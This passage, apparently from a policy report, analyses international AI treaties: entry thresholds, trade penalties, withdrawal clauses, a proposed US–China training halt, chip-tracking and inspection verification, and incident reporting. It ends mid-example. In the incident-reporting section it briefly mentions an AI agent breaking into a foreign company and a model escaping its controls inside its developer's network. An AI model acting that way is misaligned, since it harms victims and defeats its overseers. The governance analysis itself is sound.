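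The nine missing states also benefit from everyone else's restraint without binding themselves. The ten-state version of Barrett's model, in which each safety measure takes 2.5 from the state that adopts it and gives 1 to every state, helps explain this. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten join, a state that refuses gets nothing instead of 7.5, so it should join. But if the other nine would go ahead anyway, the state that refuses gets 9 without adopting the measure itself. A high threshold therefore gives a reluctant state a reason to join only if the others would abandon the treaty without it.

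The Council of Europe's AI convention takes the opposite approach. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's 46 member states, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The European Union became the first to ratify on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The organisation still counted only one ratification that summer, so the convention was not in force. Because the EU does not belong to the organisation, at least three of the next four ratifications must come from member states.

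No single state can block the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it could take effect without covering much of the world's AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Albania, Andorra, Iceland and Liechtenstein as signatories, and their four ratifications would be enough. Governments can apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or, as Ukraine declared it would when it signed, take "other appropriate measures". This choice makes joining easier for a government that doesn't want to regulate its companies in a particular way, but other members then know less about what it has promised.

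The threshold for a treaty to take effect can also depend on its members' share of the activity being regulated. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It took effect on schedule in January 1989. An AI treaty could use shares of computing power in the same way. The United States and China hold so much of it that a threshold of 90 per cent would probably give each of them, and no other state, a veto. That would be about right for a limit on frontier development, since neither would accept the limit without the other. A rule on incident reports could start with far fewer states.

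### Making it expensive to stay out

A threshold protects the states that join early but gives the rest little reason to follow. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to give them one. Its members had to stop importing the restricted chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. Members also restricted imports of goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, and a company gained less by moving there. Non-members could avoid the bans by showing that they met the protocol's limits.

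Every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, but trade terms were only one reason. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, and American officials estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would benefit the United States more than it cost, even if the country acted alone. Few people think a country would gain from halting frontier AI on its own.

The ten-state example shows how trade terms can work with a threshold. A state that stays out saves the 2.5 but gives up the benefit of 1 from its own measure, so it gains 1.5 however many others have joined. Suppose every member bans some trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.4 from each ban. An outsider then loses 1.2 and stays out when there are three members, but loses 1.6 and joins when there are four. Once there are five members, none of them gains by leaving either, because it would face four bans. If the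 treaty takes effect with five ratifications, the other five states should then join. The example generously assumes that members lose nothing from the bans.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian AI meets minimum international standards. It would not certify companies or models. National regulators would continue to deal with developers, so a government would not have to open its leading laboratories to foreign officials. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

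The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. A finance minister who has no interest in the controls may still tighten them to get the country off the list.

Members of such a system would be tempted to leave enforcement to others, since refusing imports also hurts the importer. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that, after some lead time, enforcement should become a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one could then lose its own certificate, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

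The import ban would be hard to apply. An inspector can find a banned chemical in a refrigerator, but nothing in a finished car shows which AI model helped to design its brakes. Montreal's negotiators faced a similar problem with goods made using the restricted chemicals but no longer containing them, such as some electronics, and concluded that banning those goods wasn't feasible. Customs officers also cannot stop somebody from downloading an open-weight model. A ban on selling chips would be easier to enforce, though it would have less effect on countries that make their own.

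Certification also needs an agreed standard. Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to set milestones, and governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of that summit. Three years and several summits later, there is still no agreed standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the rules of twenty jurisdictions address much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen of them define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea include a numerical threshold in the definition. A certifier could accept different laws that achieve the same result, as aviation authorities do, but it would first have to define that result.

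The choice of founding members matters even more. If the United States stayed uncertified, members would have to refuse American products that use American AI, which now include a large share of software. Few governments would do that, so the scheme is better suited to bringing in smaller countries after the largest markets have agreed than to pressuring those markets. Trager and colleagues, however, suggest starting with a small group if necessary, partly because the prospect of a smaller club could push a wider group to agree.

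Trade terms also have to let outsiders regain access by complying. China faces American limits on advanced chips whatever safety rules it adopts. The limits may slow its developers, but they don't encourage it to adopt safety rules, and they give it some reason to build its own chips. A limit that ended when China accepted inspections, for example, would give it a reason to accept them.

### Paying those who would lose

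Some states would lose by joining even if everyone else complied. Suppose the tenth state in the example gets only 0.2 from each safety measure, perhaps because it has few computers to attack. If all ten join, it gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. If it stays out while the other nine act, it gets 1.8. Trusting the others to comply wouldn't give this state a reason to join, but payments could. If each of the other nine paid it 0.3, joining would be worth 2.2 to it, and each payer would still gain 0.7 from the tenth state's membership.

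India and China expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for expensive substitutes for the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol limited. In 1990 the protocol's richer members similarly agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance in developing countries, which also had ten more years to meet the limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

An AI agreement could attract members partly by offering them services. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it, and help share safe AI technology. The regional chip pools proposed at Bridgetown could also encourage states to join if access depended on following common rules, though Barbados and its partners might reasonably object to new conditions.

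A country could join an agreement, obtain AI chips, and keep using them after it leaves. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to address this by setting different rules for chips and the equipment used to make them. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, because chips become outdated within a few years. Buying chipmaking equipment would require the consent of both the United States and China, since a country with its own factories could supply itself long after leaving.

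A fund can pay for substitutes and inspectors, but it probably can't compensate a government that believes its lead in AI protects it from attack. That government would need some assurance that its rival was giving up the same thing, and the option to leave the agreement if it wasn't.

### Leaving if the agreement fails

Finke (July 2026) examines how an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI could end. It might end because the danger has passed, or because a member leaves while the danger remains. Good terms would make the first ending more likely and the second less likely.

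For the first case, Finke looks for "relaxation conditions" under which members would raise the cap in steps. None of the obvious conditions works well:

- A fixed end date is easy to check but says nothing about whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race.
- A period without serious AI incidents would be some evidence of safety, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Safety with today's models also might not carry over to stronger ones.
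- A council of experts could judge the evidence, but governments may not want to hand it that decision.
- A single international AI project could replace the race, but governments would have to cooperate to an extent that may be unprecedented.

Finke proposes starting the cap now and deciding later how to lift it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which members studied the problem before the Montreal Protocol set limits. Finke puts the limits first because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

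A cap that expires unless members extend it makes joining easier, because no government has to accept an indefinite cap. But it moves the veto from the start of the agreement to the end. If an extension needs everyone's consent, one member could let the cap lapse by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide instead, which would help only if the subset excluded the most reluctant government.

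For the second case, Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country could overtake them. Finke therefore bases the notice period on the fastest construction to date rather than the 12 months that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take. This reason for a short notice period would be weaker if members could reliably detect or prevent such a build-up.

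Other arms agreements have made different choices:

| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | No state has withdrawn |
| New START, on nuclear weapons | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation instead |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | No state has withdrawn |
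| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |

In Finke's scenario, an outsider catches up. The notice period looks less adequate if the threat is a member with data centres already running, which could start a large training run the day its notice expired. The other members would have had only four months to prepare, and a rival with a seven-month lead would be hard to catch. They would prefer longer notice, but a state worried about being trapped in an agreement that others are breaking would want it shorter. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could build frontier AI.

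### What these terms do to the payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-state example, a state gets 5 if it defects while its rival complies and 4 if both comply, so it does better by defecting even if it fully trusts its rival to comply.

Suppose the agreement imposes a penalty of 2, perhaps through lost trade, on a state that defects alone. That state's payoff falls from 5 to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the original assurance game. Complying is again better when *p*, the chance that the rival complies, is above 2/3.

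Now suppose a quick exit or help from other members also protects a state whose rival cheats, so that the protected state gets 1 instead of 0. Complying is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Defecting is still worth 2 + *p*, so the threshold for *p* falls to 1/2.

| Terms | Defecting alone | Complying alone | Trust needed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | No level is enough |
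| Protection only | 5 | 1 | No level is enough |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 4/5 |
| Penalty of 2 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Penalty of 2 and protection | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Penalty of 3 and protection | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The second row matters most for exit clauses. If states gain more from cheating than from mutual compliance, protecting the victim doesn't help, because each state still has a reason to cheat. An exit clause is useful once a penalty or a shared fear of disaster has removed that reason.

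The penalty also has to be likely. If members detect only half of all violations, a penalty of 2 averages out to 1. Defecting alone then yields 4, the same as complying, so a state would need to be certain that its rival will comply. To bring the threshold back to 2/3, the agreement would need either better methods of checking or a penalty of 4.

### A complete draft

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) combines most of these terms in fifteen articles and proposes a halt led by the United States and China. Its four main contributors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

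The draft would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in late 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

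Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. After three years, 16 unmonitored chips could do in under a month what takes them two years today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, but allows work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

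The United States and China would form an executive council that decides by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its head could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could add members and would hold a review conference with all parties every three years. Other governments could propose amendments, but only the council could adopt them.

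None of the articles sets a threshold for entry into force. But Scher and colleagues say no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, so in practice those two would have to start it.

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them, and non-members would have no right to own large clusters of chips. If a member or non-member seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then turn to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Other members would promise not to retaliate against such "Protective Actions".

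A member could leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Unlike Finke's exit clause, which protects the state that leaves, this one protects the remaining members. That could make a halt last longer once it has begun, but it also makes joining a much bigger decision. A government that came to believe its rival was cheating would have to give up its chips before it could leave lawfully, which could make it more vulnerable to that rival.

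### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues raise many of the objections themselves. They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since governments don't accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in other fields. They also sketch a path that begins with less demanding steps, such as a joint declaration, secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The planned US–China incident channel resembles one of these steps, though neither government has described it as a move towards a halt.

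Delay also creates a technical problem. The draft restricts the training of new models but mostly doesn't restrict the use of existing ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough for their research to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption has weakened as developers have handed more of their research to AI. An agreement signed now would probably also need to restrict the use of some models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

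The next obstacle is how much countries would have to give up, since the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues answer that existing services could continue and that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it could be too short. Leaders could end a long halt early if they changed their minds. Others hope that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because an AI that could solve the problem might already be too dangerous to trust. Readers who put the risk of extinction far below 10 per cent will think the halt gives up far too much, and the treaty's design cannot settle that disagreement.

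On fairness, Scher and colleagues argue that the council reflects where power lies and that a small council can act quickly. They expect it to admit other states with enough influence, and they note that members could keep using AI under supervision. The training limits would also apply equally to the United States and China, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons. But a country outside the council would have to accept whatever amendments the two leaders agreed on, and most of the powerful models still in use would be American or Chinese. The distribution of power explains this arrangement but doesn't make it fair, and the arrangement could deter countries whose cooperation the coalition needs. Trager and colleagues would instead give seats on their organisation's board to states without frontier AI.

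Taiwan is an especially difficult case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it as a separate party to an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for international nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts without belonging to the non-proliferation treaty.

The strongest measures also raise a legal problem, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training an AI model counts. Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules make force less likely by deterring anyone from starting such training. Their draft requires members to use force only when necessary, to state their aims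 publicly and to stop once the threat has gone. They cite as precedents the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2025 air strikes on it. These show that governments will use force, but Scher and colleagues say that precedents do not prove a measure will work. Against a nuclear-armed country, a threat of force might not be believable, or might start the war it was meant to prevent.

Critics may also fear the powers governments would gain at home to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the current path is worse, because a handful of people could control a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. These safeguards would be easier to enforce in a country with independent courts.

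The council's consensus rule is a further weakness because the council must consent to any challenge inspection, a visit to a site where another member suspects a violation. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites and stop the council from finding them in breach. Smaller members could do neither. If either the United States or China cheated, the penalty would have to come from the other, which would depend on its own intelligence agencies to detect the violation.

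## Verifying that others comply

A government can use several sources, including intelligence agencies, to find out whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Verification means gathering and checking evidence about compliance. It draws on monitoring, the continuous collection of information, and on evaluation, the testing of what an AI model can do. A power meter in a data centre monitors electricity use, but somebody still has to judge whether the readings fit a permitted activity.

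Enforcement comes after verification, when states decide what to do about a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that nuclear agreements keep the two separate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

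### What has to be checked

Most proposals begin with declarations, in which each state reports its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for. Baker and colleagues divide the rest of the job into four checks:

- The chips really did the declared work.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- The state has no other large groups of chips.

All four have to work, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If three of them would each expose 95 per cent of violations and the fourth only 40 per cent, the system as a whole would catch about 40 per cent.

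Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at the factories.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced. Epoch AI has matched far fewer chips to the buildings that house them, just 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites.

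Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they do much worse below that size. This figure comes from a single study of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. Frontier developers were using around a hundred thousand chips or more in early 2025, so satellites would help to verify a cap near the frontier. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower cap, which 10,000 H100s would reach in little more than a day at the speeds they assume. Verifying a cap that low has to rely on chip records and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centres.

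A chip count doesn't show what the chips are for, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. One way to find out is to account for the chips' computing time. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to verify the logs, then check that any unaccounted-for time is too short for a banned training run.

The lower the cap, the more of a data centre's work inspectors have to account for. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A run at the upper limit of the Scher draft takes about 280,000 chip-hours (16 chips for two years), or 0.3 per cent of that. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the year's work. If the cap were a hundred times higher, 68 per cent would be enough. Rerunning samples and reading power meters both leave some error, so these methods may be unable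 to verify a strict cap at a large site even if they can verify a looser one.

Inspectors could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart think such limits could prevent the chips from being used efficiently in a large training run while still letting operators use them to answer questions. The limits would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the operator's code.

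Checking compliance with rules about a model's abilities requires testing the model itself. Tests can miss abilities that the testers fail to draw out. Testers also need proof that they have the model the developer uses, and testing a public chatbot doesn't show what a company's internal models can do. Even with the right model, graders can disagree, as they did in the joint exercise of July 2025. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify until the science of evaluation improves.

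The evidence of an incident depends on who was harmed. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign company, the victim has its own records, but if a model escapes its controls inside its developer's network, perhaps only the developer knows. When a government reports no incidents, there may have been none, or its companies may not have told it about them.

### Which methods are ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025), Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart broadly agree on what each method can do, but agree less on how soon the technical ones could work.

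| Method | What it can show | Main limit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state admits to owning and doing | Cannot reveal omissions | Now |
| Chip records | Who bought chips, and roughly how many exist | Gaps for chips already sold | Partly now |
| Inspections of data centres | Whether declared chips are still in place | Need the host's consent | Now |
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Large sites, and sometimes secret plans | Small sites, and what chips are doing | Now |
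| Staff reports and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Somebody has to talk | Now |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether work matches its declaration | Still in pilots | Months to years |
| Checks built into chips | In principle, exactly what a chip ran | Hard to secure, and to trust the maker | Years for new features |

Inspections could start at once if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Remote checks could reduce the number of visits. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, assesses a system that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal. It would be affordable but not cheap, and would give inspectors leads to follow up. CSET warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. The system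 is meant to enforce American export controls, so China would be unlikely to accept it as an impartial check.

Reports from staff need no new technology either, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 5 per cent for a team of 50 and 95 per cent for a team of 3,000. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Harack and colleagues would use them alongside other methods but not make an agreement depend on them. That caution seems right when a government in the agreement can imprison people who talk. The Paris Call's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers would help most in countries where staff can trust the courts.

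Devices attached to chips could record the data passing between the chips or measure their power use, and the results could be compared with the declared work. Harack and colleagues thought in July 2025 that focused effort might produce such devices in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart estimated that designing and testing one type would take less than two years. Baker and colleagues were more cautious, and expected that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

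Progress since then has been real but small. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware company with an interest in the field's growth, describes its own pilot, which reruns declared work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes tests at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to break the checks and publishes both failures and successes. Those results will be more informative than any developer's estimate. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on such tools.

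Checks built into chips would reveal the most, but adding new ones is slow, because manufacturers have to design the chips and several years would pass before those chips made up much of the world's supply. Some chips already have features that keep data private during computation, which could help. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals still depend on built-in meters and proofs that do not exist at the quality a treaty would need.

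Harack and colleagues also assess whole agreements, and judge that states could verify a pooled AI project today and rules on computing in data centres after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is therefore in the hardest category to verify.

### How much a check adds to confidence

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is violating an agreement. It has a check that catches 90 per cent of violations but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the cases where the rival is complying. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

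| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliance | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

An alarm means a 67 per cent chance of a violation (90 out of 135). If there is no alarm, the government's confidence that its rival is complying rises from 90 to about 99 per cent (855 out of 865).

The gain is larger with more states. If the check raises no alarm about any of five other states, each judged independently, the government's confidence that all of them comply rises from 59 to about 94 per cent.

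The chance of five clean results is only 48 per cent (0.865⁵). Even if all five states comply, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. An agreement therefore needs a way to investigate alarms before anyone imposes sanctions. A second, independent check of the same quality would settle most cases. A second alarm would raise the chance of a violation from 67 to 97 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to 17 per cent.

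Independent checks can make up for each other's weaknesses, which is why Baker and colleagues recommend several layers. If two checks each catch 70 per cent of violations, together they catch 91 per cent. But false alarms also increase. If each check has a 5 per cent false alarm rate and either can raise the alarm, the combined rate is nearly 10 per cent.

All these rates are invented, and the newer technical methods have no track record for estimating real ones. The example also fixes the chance of cheating at 10 per cent, although a good check should deter some cheating. Better detection also makes penalties a stronger deterrent. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-state example, with a penalty of 2 for defecting alone, a state must be certain that the other will comply before it complies itself if detection is 50 per cent, but only 71 per cent confident if detection is 90 per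 cent.

Detection also has to come early enough for others to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which the world's computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time others have to react. In one example, cooperation can last until about month 19. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions, but the shrinking response time is a general problem. A check that takes six months might be adequate at the start of a pause but too slow two years later.

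### One treaty without inspections and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

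In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Americans suspected the real cause but could not prove it. A Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the country's biological weapons programme, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. An insider thus provided evidence that satellites could not, but only after the violation had gone on for well over a decade.

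States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections partly because the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten their security, according to Harack and colleagues. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, without waiting for other governments to do the same. It still had nuclear weapons, so it lost little by doing this. Governments that believe a lead in AI could be decisive are unlikely to be as relaxed about a limit on frontier models.

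By contrast, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave American and Soviet inspectors extensive access. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited missile bases to check the declared numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed, and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told senators in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but said the treaty's layers of procedures were good enough.

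Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Because inspections had already ended, the dispute cannot show whether they would have prevented or exposed the alleged violation.

A comparison of two treaties also cannot prove that inspections cause compliance. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and might have destroyed the missiles anyway. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and they expect the same for AI. They also point out that AI proposals often mix two kinds of nuclear verification, the IAEA's checks on civilian programmes inside a state and the checks that rivals make on each other under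 arms control agreements. A frontier AI agreement would probably need both, because each government would have to oversee its own companies and then convince the other that it had done so.

### Openness and secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the two sides never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the type that required inspections.

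AI makes this conflict worse in one respect, because a model's weights are data and an inspector with enough access could copy the whole product. An inspector who visits a missile factory may learn something about the missiles but can't leave with one. A government may also refuse access for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about the forces protecting his regime.

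Most of the proposed answers try to let an inspector learn whether a rule was kept and nothing else. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work in four steps:

1. While the chips run, trusted hardware turns the code and data into a short string of characters, which does not reveal the contents but would change if anyone altered them.
2. The operator gives the string to the inspectors.
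3. Later, the operator loads the real code and data into a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and secure. The centre recalculates the string to make sure that they match.
4. The centre runs the agreed tests and releases only the results, such as a pass or a fail.

The difficulty is making hardware that both sides trust. Nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese inspectors would have reason to doubt an American chip, and American inspectors a Chinese one. Devices outside the chip could be simpler, and the two countries could make them together with older technology. The British AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic using privacy features on existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions of these features.

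Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory replace some of this hardware. Such a proof shows that a statement is true, for instance that a training run stayed below a compute limit, without revealing why. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent analyses consider these proofs promising but impractical for frontier training, so rules on training compute still rely on self-reporting. Proving what a finished model did is also slow. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) report that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds to prove that a model with billions of parameters produced a single answer, and they propose a quicker check based on samples.

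Governments also have cheaper ways to limit what inspections reveal. They can keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors see less on the way in. They can also agree to check some records only after a delay, when they are less sensitive, though a long delay would leave little time to respond.

Daley doubts that better technology will end the conflict between verification and secrecy. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations in the host's records, but it would also help them work out secrets from the same records. The host might then release less, leaving more uncertainty, which opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country could cite to demand more access. This is a serious objection to schemes that send large amounts of data to the other side. It matters less for a system that releases only a pass or a fail, if anyone can build one that both governments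 trust.

Verification can also harm people who have nothing to do with an agreement. Baker and colleagues warn that it could centralise information and power, and suggest limiting checks to very large computing projects. They would also require several parties to approve any use of hardware that can switch chips off.

### Incident reports as a first step

Governments could exchange reports of AI incidents without waiting for new hardware or opening their data centres. The United States and China could do this through the channel they plan to set up. A report would need to give the date, the type of system, what the system did and what harm resulted, but not the model's weights or training methods.

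A government first has to learn about incidents at home. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies can check the companies' claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, calls this a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. Similar national laws could supply the facts for an international exchange.

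Each side could partly check the other's reports against its own evidence. Suppose Chinese agencies find eight cases in a year in which American models entered Chinese systems, and the American report includes seven of them. China would have some reason to trust the report's account of incidents elsewhere. If the report included only two, China would know that the US government was either hiding incidents or not hearing about them. This works only for incidents with foreign victims, so the reporting of accidents inside a developer's own network would still depend on the honesty of companies, regulators and staff.

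Several proposals would build on such an exchange. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* suggests a phased start in which technical officials and industry representatives take part and both sides review incidents afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two governments also share some information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, and leave less sensitive subjects to meetings of non-government experts.

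A state's honest incident reports would be only weak evidence that it would keep to a cap on training, because it has much more to gain from hiding a frontier project than from hiding an accident. Incident reporting would still give officials practice in agreeing on definitions, protecting sensitive details and resolving disputed reports, which inspectors under a stricter agreement would also have to do.

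## Divided legislatures and the approval of international commitments

Two governments can exchange incident reports with little more than an order to their officials. But inspectors checking a cap on AI training have to enter private data centres, and in a democracy the legislature usually has to give them that right. A rival government therefore has to judge both whether a president or prime minister intends to keep a promise and whether they can get the necessary legislation passed.

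### Four obstacles to approval

People use "gridlock" for several conditions that block agreements in different ways. One is divided government, in which one party controls the executive and another controls at least one legislative chamber. The opposition may then reject an agreement because it dislikes the terms or because it doesn't want to give the executive a success.

A divided legislature can block an agreement even when no rival party controls it. Different parties may control its chambers, or the majority may be too small or too split to pass contested measures. In January 2019 the British House of Commons rejected Theresa May's withdrawal agreement with the EU by 432 votes to 202. The 118 members of her Conservative Party who voted against it decided the result, and she lost two more votes that spring.

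A legislature is polarised when the parties' positions are far apart and few members fall in between. This hardly affects a government that can pass an agreement with its own side's votes, but it matters a great deal when a supermajority rule requires votes from the other side. Such rules can defeat an agreement that the executive and most legislators want. In December 2012, when Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, US senators voted 61–38 for the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, but it failed because it needed 66 votes.

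### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A negotiator has to reach a deal with foreign governments and get it approved at home by legislators, parties and interest groups. Putnam called the deals that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, argued more generally that policy becomes harder to change as veto players grow more numerous, their positions move further apart and each becomes more united internally. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy.

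Suppose an American president and another government are negotiating the share of new frontier models that their two countries must send to outside testers. The other government wants a high share and would reject anything below 40 per cent. The president wants a low share but would accept up to 80 per cent. Senators have lower limits. The last column assumes that the negotiators settle halfway between the lowest and highest shares that everyone would accept.

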